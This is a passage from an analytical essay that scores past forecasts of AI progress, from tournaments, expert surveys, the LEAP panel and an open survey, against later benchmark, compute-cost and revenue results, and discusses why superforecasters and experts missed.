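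The MATH record also depends on whether models may use calculators or run code. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs scored 84.3%, almost 15 points above the official record from June. If that score had come before the deadline and counted, the result would have been at about the 80th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast instead of the 41st. The score would also have passed the 2024 Metaculus median ten months early.

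In the comments on *AI forecasting two years in*, someone who had helped collect the human scores on MATH argued that a score that a model achieved by running code should not count. The people who took the test had no calculators, and the contests that the problems come from ban them. A short program can solve some of the problems by trying a thousand possibilities, so a model that runs code can succeed without much mathematical reasoning. Others replied that the tools run on the same hardware as the model, and that the purpose of a benchmark is to find out what AI can do.

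The rule was hard to find. Its supporter had stated it in a comment on Barnett's question in early 2022, but the text of the question Steinhardt was forecasting didn't mention it. In July 2022, Steinhardt treated calculators as a possible source of progress and gave about a 50% chance that someone would try one if a company published a large paper on mathematics that year. A forecaster and a judge could therefore have read the question differently.

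### One surprise or several

If the 90% intervals had been well calibrated and the four results independent, two or more would have fallen outside with a probability of

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 5%.

But MATH and MMLU both depend on progress in language models. If they count as a single result, there are three results, and well-calibrated forecasters would miss at least one of the three 27% of the time. The number of misses is therefore weak evidence of poor calibration. The size of the MATH miss is stronger evidence, since Planned Obsolescence notes that the crowd considered even a score above 20% extremely unlikely.

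The later MATH targets add little to this. Once Minerva had scored 50.3%, the 2021 forecasts of 21% for 2023 and 31% for 2024 were certain to be too low, and the forecast of 52% for 2025 was almost certain to be. The four yearly misses on MATH therefore mostly reflect one surprise. Experts and superforecasters who answered questions about both tests in 2022 also underestimated progress, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, but their forecasts covered the same surge in language models.

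After the first year, Steinhardt worried that AI capabilities were advancing faster than expected while safety, represented by the adversarial images, was advancing more slowly. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* (2024) compared the 2021 forecasts for 2024 with the results and found that MATH and MMLU scores were far above the forecasts, while scores on the video test and the adversarial images were somewhat below. Video recognition is a capability, so these results fit a split between language and vision better than one between capabilities and safety. One possible reason is that researchers moved from vision to language after GPT-3, but two tests of each kind are too few to establish this.

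The contest gives good reason to leave a wide upper range when forecasting scores on a new language benchmark where models still score close to zero. It doesn't show that crowds underestimate AI progress in general, because the errors on the two vision tests were small.

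## Superforecasters against domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Anyone could enter the Hypermind contest, so its results don't show whether people with a proven forecasting record, or people who know the subject, would have done better. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared these two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants estimated the risk of global catastrophe from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes up to 2100. They also answered many shorter-term questions, including some on MATH and MMLU.

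Few earlier studies had made this comparison. According to the review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, the best of them found that forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. In others, the experts had aims besides accuracy or were too few to produce a good combined forecast.

### Four stages and several kinds of reward

Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, while other accounts give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), FRI then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated again and submitted new forecasts. In the fourth stage,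 participants could revise their forecasts after reading the arguments of another merged group.

There were 59 questions. Many asked about several dates, and FRI's later count of 172 questions apparently treats each date separately.

FRI offered prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030. It can't reward accuracy about 2100 in time to motivate anyone, so it also paid participants for writing arguments that persuaded others and for predicting what others would forecast, which is called reciprocal scoring. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes these rewards as a test of whether such skills are early signs of reliable long-range forecasting.

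*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months, neither the superforecasters nor the experts had persuaded the other group to change its views materially. One participant later recalled being on a team of about a dozen people, most with anonymous usernames, and waiting more than a week for replies. According to a commenter on FRI's announcement, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out, so the roughly half of experts who finished were unusually committed.

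### Forecasts of four AI results

In 2025 FRI scored the 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. Four of them were about AI tests. QuALITY consists of multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary school students, and AI systems first performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

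| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Participants forecast the year in which an AI would first win gold at the Olympiad, and the table gives the probability they put on 2025 or earlier. When the tournament closed, three contests remained through 2025, so 2.3% averages less than 1% per contest.

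A test score can take so many values that the probability of any exact one is close to zero, so it is more useful to estimate the probability a forecaster gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. On questions about quantities, FRI asked for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of each person's forecast, and the probability can be estimated by linear interpolation between them. For example, a score four tenths of the way from the 75th percentile to the 95th is at the 83rd, so the forecaster gave a 17% chance to a score that high or higher. If the score is above the 95th percentile, the analyst has to assume a shape for the rest of the distribution.

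The group's forecast also depends on how the analyst combines its members' forecasts. If three people give 2%, 5% and 41%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16%. A few experts who give very high probabilities could therefore raise the experts' mean even if the typical expert differs little from the typical superforecaster.

The experts could have assigned higher probabilities to the results because they expected higher scores or because they were less certain. If both groups' forecasts were bell curves of the same width, the experts' curves for the three test scores were centred 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher. Greater uncertainty alone could explain the gap on MATH, where the experts' curve would have to be 1.7 times as wide as the superforecasters'. On QuALITY it would have to be five times as wide, so the experts almost certainly expected higher scores there.

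The results surprised the superforecasters much more than the experts. In this tournament, the MATH and MMLU results were only at about the experts' 79th and 75th percentiles, and an unbiased forecaster would see results at least that high on about a quarter of questions. Sarma and colleagues, however, write that progress on benchmarks such as MATH fell in the "far right tail" of what both AI experts and superforecasters had predicted.

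### Spending on the largest training run

The tournament also asked for forecasts of the computing cost of the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024. According to Hadshar, the median forecast was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post from 2023, pointed out that a leak had already put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before the tournament closed, so if the leak was right, a company had already spent more than either median. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* shows that by the end of 2024, a similar question about the costliest training run had resolved at $178 million for one year, about three times the experts' median and five times the superforecasters'.

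In explaining their low forecasts, several teams noted that the largest runs had cost around $10 million for some years. One calculated that the earlier trend implied an experiment costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion in 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Extending that trend to 2023 or 2024 gave $200 billion, more than the largest companies could spend, so the team expected costs to stay roughly where they were. Others expected smaller models because training text was running short, or thought that technology companies were cutting their budgets. The teams were right to reject $200 billion, but costs could grow far more slowly than the trend and still end up well above $35 million.

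The forecasts for later dates also implied little growth. Hadshar calculates that the superforecasters' ranges for 2024 and 2050 imply growth in spending of 6% to 11% a year, and the experts' ranges 6% to 20%. Epoch AI more recently estimated that training costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year. That rate can't last until 2050, but a few years of it would produce as much growth as the superforecasters expected over decades. The experts initially forecast much higher spending in 2030 than the superforecasters did, then lowered their forecasts after the discussion, which probably made them less accurate.

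The experts in this comparison come from every field, and about a third of those who answered worked on neither AI nor existential risk in general.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes another question, about the lowest price of a billion operations per second on "a widely-used processor". The question doesn't specify which numerical precision counts, so a forecaster could understand the trend in hardware prices and still misjudge how the question would be resolved.

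### Why the groups tied over all 38 questions

FRI found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall, although the experts did better on the AI tests. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles of participants, and the differences were not statistically significant.

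One reason is that four questions have little influence on an average over 38 questions. If the experts led by half a standard deviation on each of the four and tied on the rest, their overall lead would be only 0.05 standard deviations.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture.

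Comparing people only within their own fields makes the overall tie between superforecasters and domain experts harder to interpret. The scores don't measure how AI specialists would have done on hydrogen or how climate specialists would have done on AI. AI specialists could have done better than superforecasters on AI while climate specialists did worse than superforecasters on climate, and the overall result could still be a tie.

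### Two simple rules that individuals could not beat

FRI also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either algorithm, but they did far better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The organisers attribute the algorithms' success partly to the choice of questions. Many were about quantities that change slowly, so a forecast based on the latest value or trend is usually close to right. People who adjust that forecast in response to news often make it less accurate.

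Other questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. If ten independent events each have a 3% chance, there is a 74% chance that none happens. In that case, someone who answered 0% every time scores better than someone who gave the correct 3%. The correct forecaster would come out ahead only over a much longer period. A few years without such events therefore make a rule of always predicting no change look better than it is, and the tournament's questions covered only about three years.

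The no-change rule would have done badly on AI tests, because the record scores on MATH and MMLU both rose by at least 19 points between June 2022 and the end of 2023. The overall result is therefore no reason to assume that AI scores will stay the same.

FRI found that the participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of participants to the 84th. Taking the median removes most of the errors that differ from person to person but keeps any error that everyone shares.

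Suppose a quantity is about to rise by 4 units. The forecasters as a group are 3 units too low, and individual forecasts are scattered around the group's centre with a standard deviation of 4. A typical individual error is then

√(3² + 4²) = 5 units,

which is worse than the error of 4 from predicting no change. With 40 forecasters, the median's own random error has a standard deviation of about 0.8, so its typical total error is

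√(3² + 0.8²) = 3.1 units,

which is better than no change. The real results followed a similar pattern. FRI found weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change algorithm, but none that they beat the extended trend.

In this example, adding forecasters could never bring the error below 3 units. Most participants underestimated AI progress, so a larger crowd of similar people would have been wrong by almost as much.

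### What four results can show about who forecasts AI better

The experts' forecasts fitted the four AI results better. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios in the table would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But all four depended on the same advance in language models, and MATH and the Olympiad both test mathematics. By the formula for correlated questions in the section on the Metaculus tournament, four results with a correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as 1.6 independent ones, which reduces the ratio to about 5 to 1. Even that is somewhat too high, because using the actual score as the threshold exaggerates the advantage of whichever group predicted higher scores.

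Correlation between the four results also weakens the evidence that the superforecasters' distributions were faulty. All four fell in roughly the top fifth of those distributions. For a well-calibrated group, this would happen about once in 600 times if the results were independent, but one time in five if they always moved together.

The experts' more accurate forecasts do not prove that they understood AI better, because anyone who generally expects fast technological progress would have beaten the superforecasters on these four questions. The climate forecasts suggest that the experts leaned that way. Distinguishing knowledge from optimism would also require AI questions on which progress turned out slower than expected, since an informed forecaster would still do well on those but an optimist would not.

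It is also unclear what kind of expertise the experts had. FRI had two analysts classify applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settle disagreements. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, according to his account quoted in Astral Codex Ten, but he saw only a small part of the tournament. A commenter on FRI's announcement cites the report as saying that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many people in that movement follow AI closely and take its risks seriously. The experts' advantage may have come from paying attention to recent results, which a generalist could also do.

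McCluskey thought that many superforecasters saw the progress of 2022 as more of the hype that had disappointed people before. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A generalist who starts from past cases could reasonably have held that view then. The misses don't show that they would be as sceptical given today's record.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, while AI experts did better but also underestimated it. This matches the tournament's pattern in a later period, though AI advanced quickly in both periods.

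Short-run accuracy also doesn't show which group to believe about long-term risks. FRI found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100.

Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament doesn't resolve until 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters if he does, but the superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times as much as the experts if he doesn't.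 A negative result would therefore be very weak evidence about which group forecasts AI better.

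## Surveys and standing panels of AI researchers

The 2022 tournament asked a few dozen experts to spend months on their forecasts. Surveys reach far more researchers but take much less of each one's time. In the best-known series, Katja Grace and AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ask researchers who have recently published machine learning papers when AI will be able to do particular things.

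| Survey | Whom the organisers contacted | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% |
| Summer 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | Authors at five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey. Respondents received $50 regardless of their answers and took about 16 minutes. The researchers compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, which matters because companies build the leading models. Highly cited researchers were also less likely to reply, but citation counts made no significant difference to forecasts of human-level AI.

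### How respondents gave their forecasts

The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, 32 of them carried over from 2016. The tasks included folding laundry, writing a school history essay and proving publishable theorems. Each respondent saw four, so each task drew about 250 answers. Respondents estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

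Half the respondents gave the number of years until a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The survey team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. If one respondent's curve gives a 90% chance within ten years and another's gives 20%, the combined chance is 55%. The published date for a task is the year in which the combined chance reaches 50%.

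### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 forecasts for all 32 tasks, using the median answers of respondents who gave their forecasts as years. He counted a task as feasible if an AI system had publicly done it by February 2023. By his count, 10 of the 32 were feasible (90% interval 7 to 15), and the experts had expected about nine.

The experts' Brier score was 0.21. It would have been 0.27 if every predicted date had been one and a half times as far away, and 0.29 if every date had been closer by the same factor. Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well and that their forecasts deserved slightly more trust.

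How good a score of 0.21 is depends on the comparison. One commenter took 0.25 as the score for random guessing. Levermore replied that always answering 50% scores 0.25, and that random guessing scores worse. The table adds two comparisons calculated from his published data.

| Way of answering | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% or 100% by coin toss | 0.50 |
| 10%, 50% or 90% at random | 0.36 |
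| Any probability at random | 0.33 |
| The experts' probabilities, shuffled among the tasks | 0.27 |
| 50% every time | 0.25 |
| 29% every time | 0.22 |
| The experts | 0.21 |

The most demanding comparison is with a forecast of 29%, the experts' own average probability, for every task. That forecast would have scored 0.215, and the experts scored 0.213. They were right about how many tasks AI would master but knew little about which ones. They ranked the tasks better than chance, but only by enough to make up for the risk of giving them different probabilities.

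The experts distinguished little between tasks. For 13 of the 32, their median answer was a 10% chance after 5 years and a 50% chance after 10. These included transcribing speech, assembling any Lego set and using a robot body to beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres. Levermore counted four of the 13 as achieved.

Levermore rounded each probability down to the nearest one the experts had stated, which he thought was unfair to the experts. Interpolating between their answers gives almost the same score, 0.22. The score depends more on judgments about what AI had achieved. Levermore decided that no AI could yet write a school history essay good enough for high marks. Alexander decided in *Through a Glass Darkly* that one could, and changing that one judgment raises the experts' score to 0.24.

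Alexander graded the same list by asking whether AI achieved each task before or after the experts' median date. Six were early and six were late, so he found no bias in either direction. Only one result fell outside the experts' 90% range. They had been nearly sure that AI would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, and it had not.

### Forecasts of things that had already happened

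The 2022 survey repeated the questions word for word, and Alexander judged it much more harshly. The table covers the nine tasks he counted as reached throughout his analysis. The last column, from Grace and colleagues, gives the change in the average predicted wait until a 50% chance of reaching each task, after they trimmed extreme answers.

| Task | Reached | Median date given in 2016 | Median date given in 2022 | Years by which the wait shortened, 2022 to 2023 |
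|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker at World Series level | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 | 1.0 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2021 | 2020–21 | 2025 | 0.2 |
| Write simple Python code | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 | 2.5 |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 | 0.9 |
| Answer factual questions, with web access | 2022 | 2021 | 2026–27 | 1.6 |
| Answer open-ended questions, with web access | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 | 2.3 |
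| Answer questions with no settled answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 | 5.0 |
| Explain its moves in a game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 | 1.8 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 | 1.2 |

In 2022 the respondents predicted dates that were too late for all nine tasks. AI managed eight of them before the date by which they had given it a 10% chance. It had already managed at least three when they answered, including poker, at which an AI called Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019.

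Respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something already done, and so thought the question meant something harder. Alexander tested this explanation with five tasks that could not have caused this confusion, because ChatGPT achieved them a few months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. The order in which they expected tasks to be achieved was also almost unrelated to the actual order, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

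Alexander suspects that many respondents were expressing how hard a task sounded. Someone who always translates "difficult but not impossible" into about six years would answer 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. Their expected date would move a year later every year, while a firm prediction would stay the same. Between the two surveys, the typical date moved three years later in six years, halfway between those cases. If he is right, the 2016 respondents did well because their usual answers of five to ten years happened to suit the period that followed.

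The 2023 survey took place after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, fourteen months after the previous survey. A respondent whose expected date had not changed would therefore have given a wait about 1.2 years shorter. By that standard, the expected dates for sorting lists, grouping images and playing poker moved later, and the date for school essays did not change. The wait shortened most for answering questions with no settled answer, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 8.9 years, which barely includes the 1.2 years that would mean an unchanged date. The combined date for writing simple Python code moved from around 2027 to 2025, although according to Alexander an AI had been able to do this since 2021.

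Across all 32 tasks, the dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. In the journal version of the 2023 study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also compared the dates for 18 tasks with those from 2016. Fifteen had later dates in the newer surveys, despite the progress in between.

Most respondents in each survey were new. Only 45 of the roughly 740 people who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so the average could change without anyone changing their mind. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) ran a similar survey in late 2019 that included some of the 2016 respondents. These returning respondents' forecast for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, but there were too few of them for the change to be statistically significant. The researchers' forecasts for several nearer milestones had moved earlier.

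### Effects of the wording

The surveys asked about human-level AI in two ways. One question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

| Survey | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations |
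|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates for tasks and for occupations are between 69 and 104 years apart, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider four specific ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Going through examples may have made automating every occupation seem harder. Also, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

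Asking for probabilities instead of years also produced later dates. In 2023, respondents who gave years put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who gave probabilities. In 2016, people who gave years thought AI would have an even chance of composing a top-forty song after 10 years, while people asked for the probability within 10 years said 27.5%. The effect is less consistent across individual tasks, however. When Levermore checked ten tasks, asking for probabilities gave later dates for five, the same date for three and earlier dates for two.

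A third method derived the timing from past progress. Respondents estimated what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 from the direct question about tasks and 93 from the one about occupations.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for all tasks changed by 13 years, which is less than either wording effect. The change still reflects a real change in opinion, because both surveys used the same mixture of wordings, and authors from the two original conferences answered much like those from the newly added conferences. The wording effects make it unwise to quote 2047 as the date AI researchers expect. In a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace wrote that the results of a 2024 survey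 should be out soon.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel, LEAP, that answers new questions every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its 339 experts as people policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Not everyone takes part in every round, or wave. The second wave had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

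The experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, nearly three times as long as Grace's respondents, and explain their answers in writing. For quantities, such as the share of American working hours that AI will assist in 2030, they give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. For other questions, they estimate the chance of an event by a certain date or predict the year in which it will happen.

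A few questions have no outside measure, so panelists predict what the panel itself will say later. In one, they predict what share of panelists in 2030 will describe the preceding years of AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. The institute first reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of that outcome. It changed its wording after critics pointed out that panelists had been asked for the share who would choose each description, not the probability of an outcome. The two can differ greatly. Someone certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" would answer 23% while giving almost no chance to "rapid" being the most common choice.

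Because the panel keeps the same members, it can also measure whether individuals change their minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares 264 experts' and superforecasters' ratings of AI's expected impact by 2040, given on a ten-level scale in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

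### Panel forecasts that can already be checked

The Forecasting Research Institute has reported the panel's accuracy on individual questions. The first was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. According to the institute, the median expert in late 2025 predicted a best score on the hardest problems of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than predicted. One reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of only 15 problems. On a set that small, the gap between 14% and 33% is about three problems.

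The panel also forecast METR's time horizons at a success rate of 80%. The longest was 1.5 hours when the wave opened on 20 April 2026. For the end of the year, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR published a time horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two.

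The experts' median almost exactly matches a horizon that starts at 1.5 hours and doubles every seven months, the doubling time METR estimated for 2019 to early 2025. Doubling every four months, the pace of more recent models, would have given 6.4 hours. By November, the best public models had a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If the ratio of their 80% horizon to their 50% horizon is the same as GPT-5's, their 80% horizon is about five hours, and both medians were too low. This estimate is rough because the tasks have changed and the ratio varies between models.

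The longer-range forecasts look harder to defend. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. If the horizon doubled only every seven months from the Mythos result, it would still reach eight hours in about February 2027.

In August and September 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by then the survey took place. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the remaining six, came in November 2026 with the help of AI.

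The median expert's forecast of 60% did reasonably well on the question as asked, with a Brier score of 0.16. The timing was more surprising, because a constant yearly probability that adds up to 60% over the 15 years gives only about a 7% chance of a solution by November 2026. Anyone who expected AI to improve gradually would have put that chance lower still. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Murphy and colleagues estimate that these differences account for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

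Respondents to Grace's 2023 survey had given a similar achievement an even chance of happening within 27 years. The survey's version required an AI to solve a long-standing problem without further human input, so whether the Riemann proof qualifies depends on how much people contributed to it.

The Forecasting Research Institute published a separate study, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, in July 2025. Most experts in the study expected AI models to reach a threshold on a virology test around 2030, but models had already reached it. As with poker in Grace's 2022 survey, the experts were wrong about what AI could already do. A forecaster who starts from an outdated score will be wrong even if they estimate the rate of progress correctly.

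These examples may make the panel look more pessimistic about AI than a full set of results would, because a question about 2030 or 2040 can be graded in 2026 only if AI has already reached the goal. If nobody had made any progress on the Millennium problems, that question would still be open and couldn't yet be counted against the experts who gave 81%. The forecast of time horizons at the end of 2026 is better evidence because its date is close and fixed in advance.

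### Opinion and forecasting skill

The surveys are good evidence of what AI researchers believe, because no other source covers thousands of them and the repeated questions show when opinion shifts. They are much weaker evidence of how well anyone can forecast AI. Grace's respondents earned nothing extra for being right, and only 7.6% said they had given a great deal of thought to when human-level AI would arrive. Respondents with money or a reputation at stake would probably have first checked whether an AI had already won at poker. The 2022 dates therefore reflect how closely respondents followed results outside their own specialties at least as much as how well they could predict new ones.

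Skilled forecasters would not necessarily have avoided the larger errors. In the 2022 tournament, which offered prizes for accuracy, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the MATH result surprised superforecasters even more than it surprised experts. On the panel's question about time horizons in 2026, the superforecasters' median was only six minutes higher than the experts'.

The superforecasters may be becoming less cautious, however. When the two groups disagreed in the panel's first three waves, the superforecasters usually expected less progress than the experts. By spring 2026 they expected the eight-hour horizon two years earlier than the experts did, and artificial general intelligence slightly earlier, in 2047 compared with the experts' 2050. Because both groups answer the same questions on the same dates, the panel will be able to test whether this change made the superforecasters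 more accurate.

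## An open survey, a scenario and personal forecasts checked against results

The researchers in the surveys and on the panel took part because organisers invited them. Other people forecast AI because they follow it closely and want a record of their accuracy. These forecasters usually know the latest benchmark scores, which many of the surveyed researchers did not. They also tend to share a view of where AI is heading, so their errors may all be in the same direction.

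### The AI Digest survey for 2025

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest invited anyone to predict several measures of AI for the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents. The organisers found them through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. A few well-known AI researchers published their answers, which probably brought in some of their followers.

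According to Epoch AI, 73% of the respondents had some experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The published researchers whom Grace surveyed in 2023 gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2047. Three quarters of the respondents to the open survey saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. This group was probably more likely than others to overestimate AI progress in a single year.

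| Benchmark | Best score given to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (tasks on a computer desktop) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

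The median forecasts missed by at most 20 points on the four tests scored in percentages, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 26 to 48.

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so scores above 1 are possible. The result of 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks the newest models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher if tested. Some respondents predicted scores above 1.82, the average of the seven tasks' maximum scores listed in the survey's background notes.

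The overall FrontierMath median was within a point of the result by chance, because forecasts that were too low and too high offset each other. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24%, twelve times the previous record. The median was about 30 points too low among respondents who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. OpenAI measured the 24% itself, whereas the final score comes from Epoch AI, whose measurements tend to be lower. Epoch's best score for o3 was 18.7%.

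### The misses on Cybench, SWE-bench and OSWorld

Epoch AI thinks the few dozen respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts made two mistakes. Some reasoned from how hard the test sounded instead of extending the trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they would draw attention to the danger.

Respondents also saw an outdated best score of 35%. A US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, which Binksmith and colleagues learned later. The median forecast was a rise of 27 points. The same rise from 45% would have given 72%, so the outdated score could account for half of the error.

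Respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, though their reasons were mostly sound. They argued that reasoning models suit programming problems, that companies work specifically to raise this score, and that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI agrees with all three arguments and is puzzled that the record stopped at 81%, since faulty questions probably make up only 5% to 10% of the test. But all the models Epoch had run solved only 87% of the problems between them, so a single model would have had to solve every one of those problems and a few more to score 88%.

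For OSWorld, Epoch AI first gave a result of 66.3%, six points above the median forecast, and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error. The corrected record is just above the 72.4% that computer science students scored when the test was new. Neither result is directly comparable with the 24.5% that respondents started from, because the test's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the tasks use live web pages.

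A much smaller group answered the same questions on Metaculus. Eight forecasters expected 70.3% on Cybench and ten expected 70.8% on OSWorld, both closer to the result than the survey's median. Twelve expected 89.3% on SWE-bench Verified, overshooting slightly more than the survey's median. People can revise a Metaculus forecast while the question is open, so this group may have had later information.

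Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on the benchmarks than the others did, but they were no more accurate. Those who expected such machines later scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

### Revenue, risk ratings and public concern

Respondents made their largest error on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

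Some of them may have confused this with revenue for the whole year, but few of the written explanations suggest it. A better explanation starts with the baseline. The survey listed revenues that added up to $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, which splits into two nearly equal parts:

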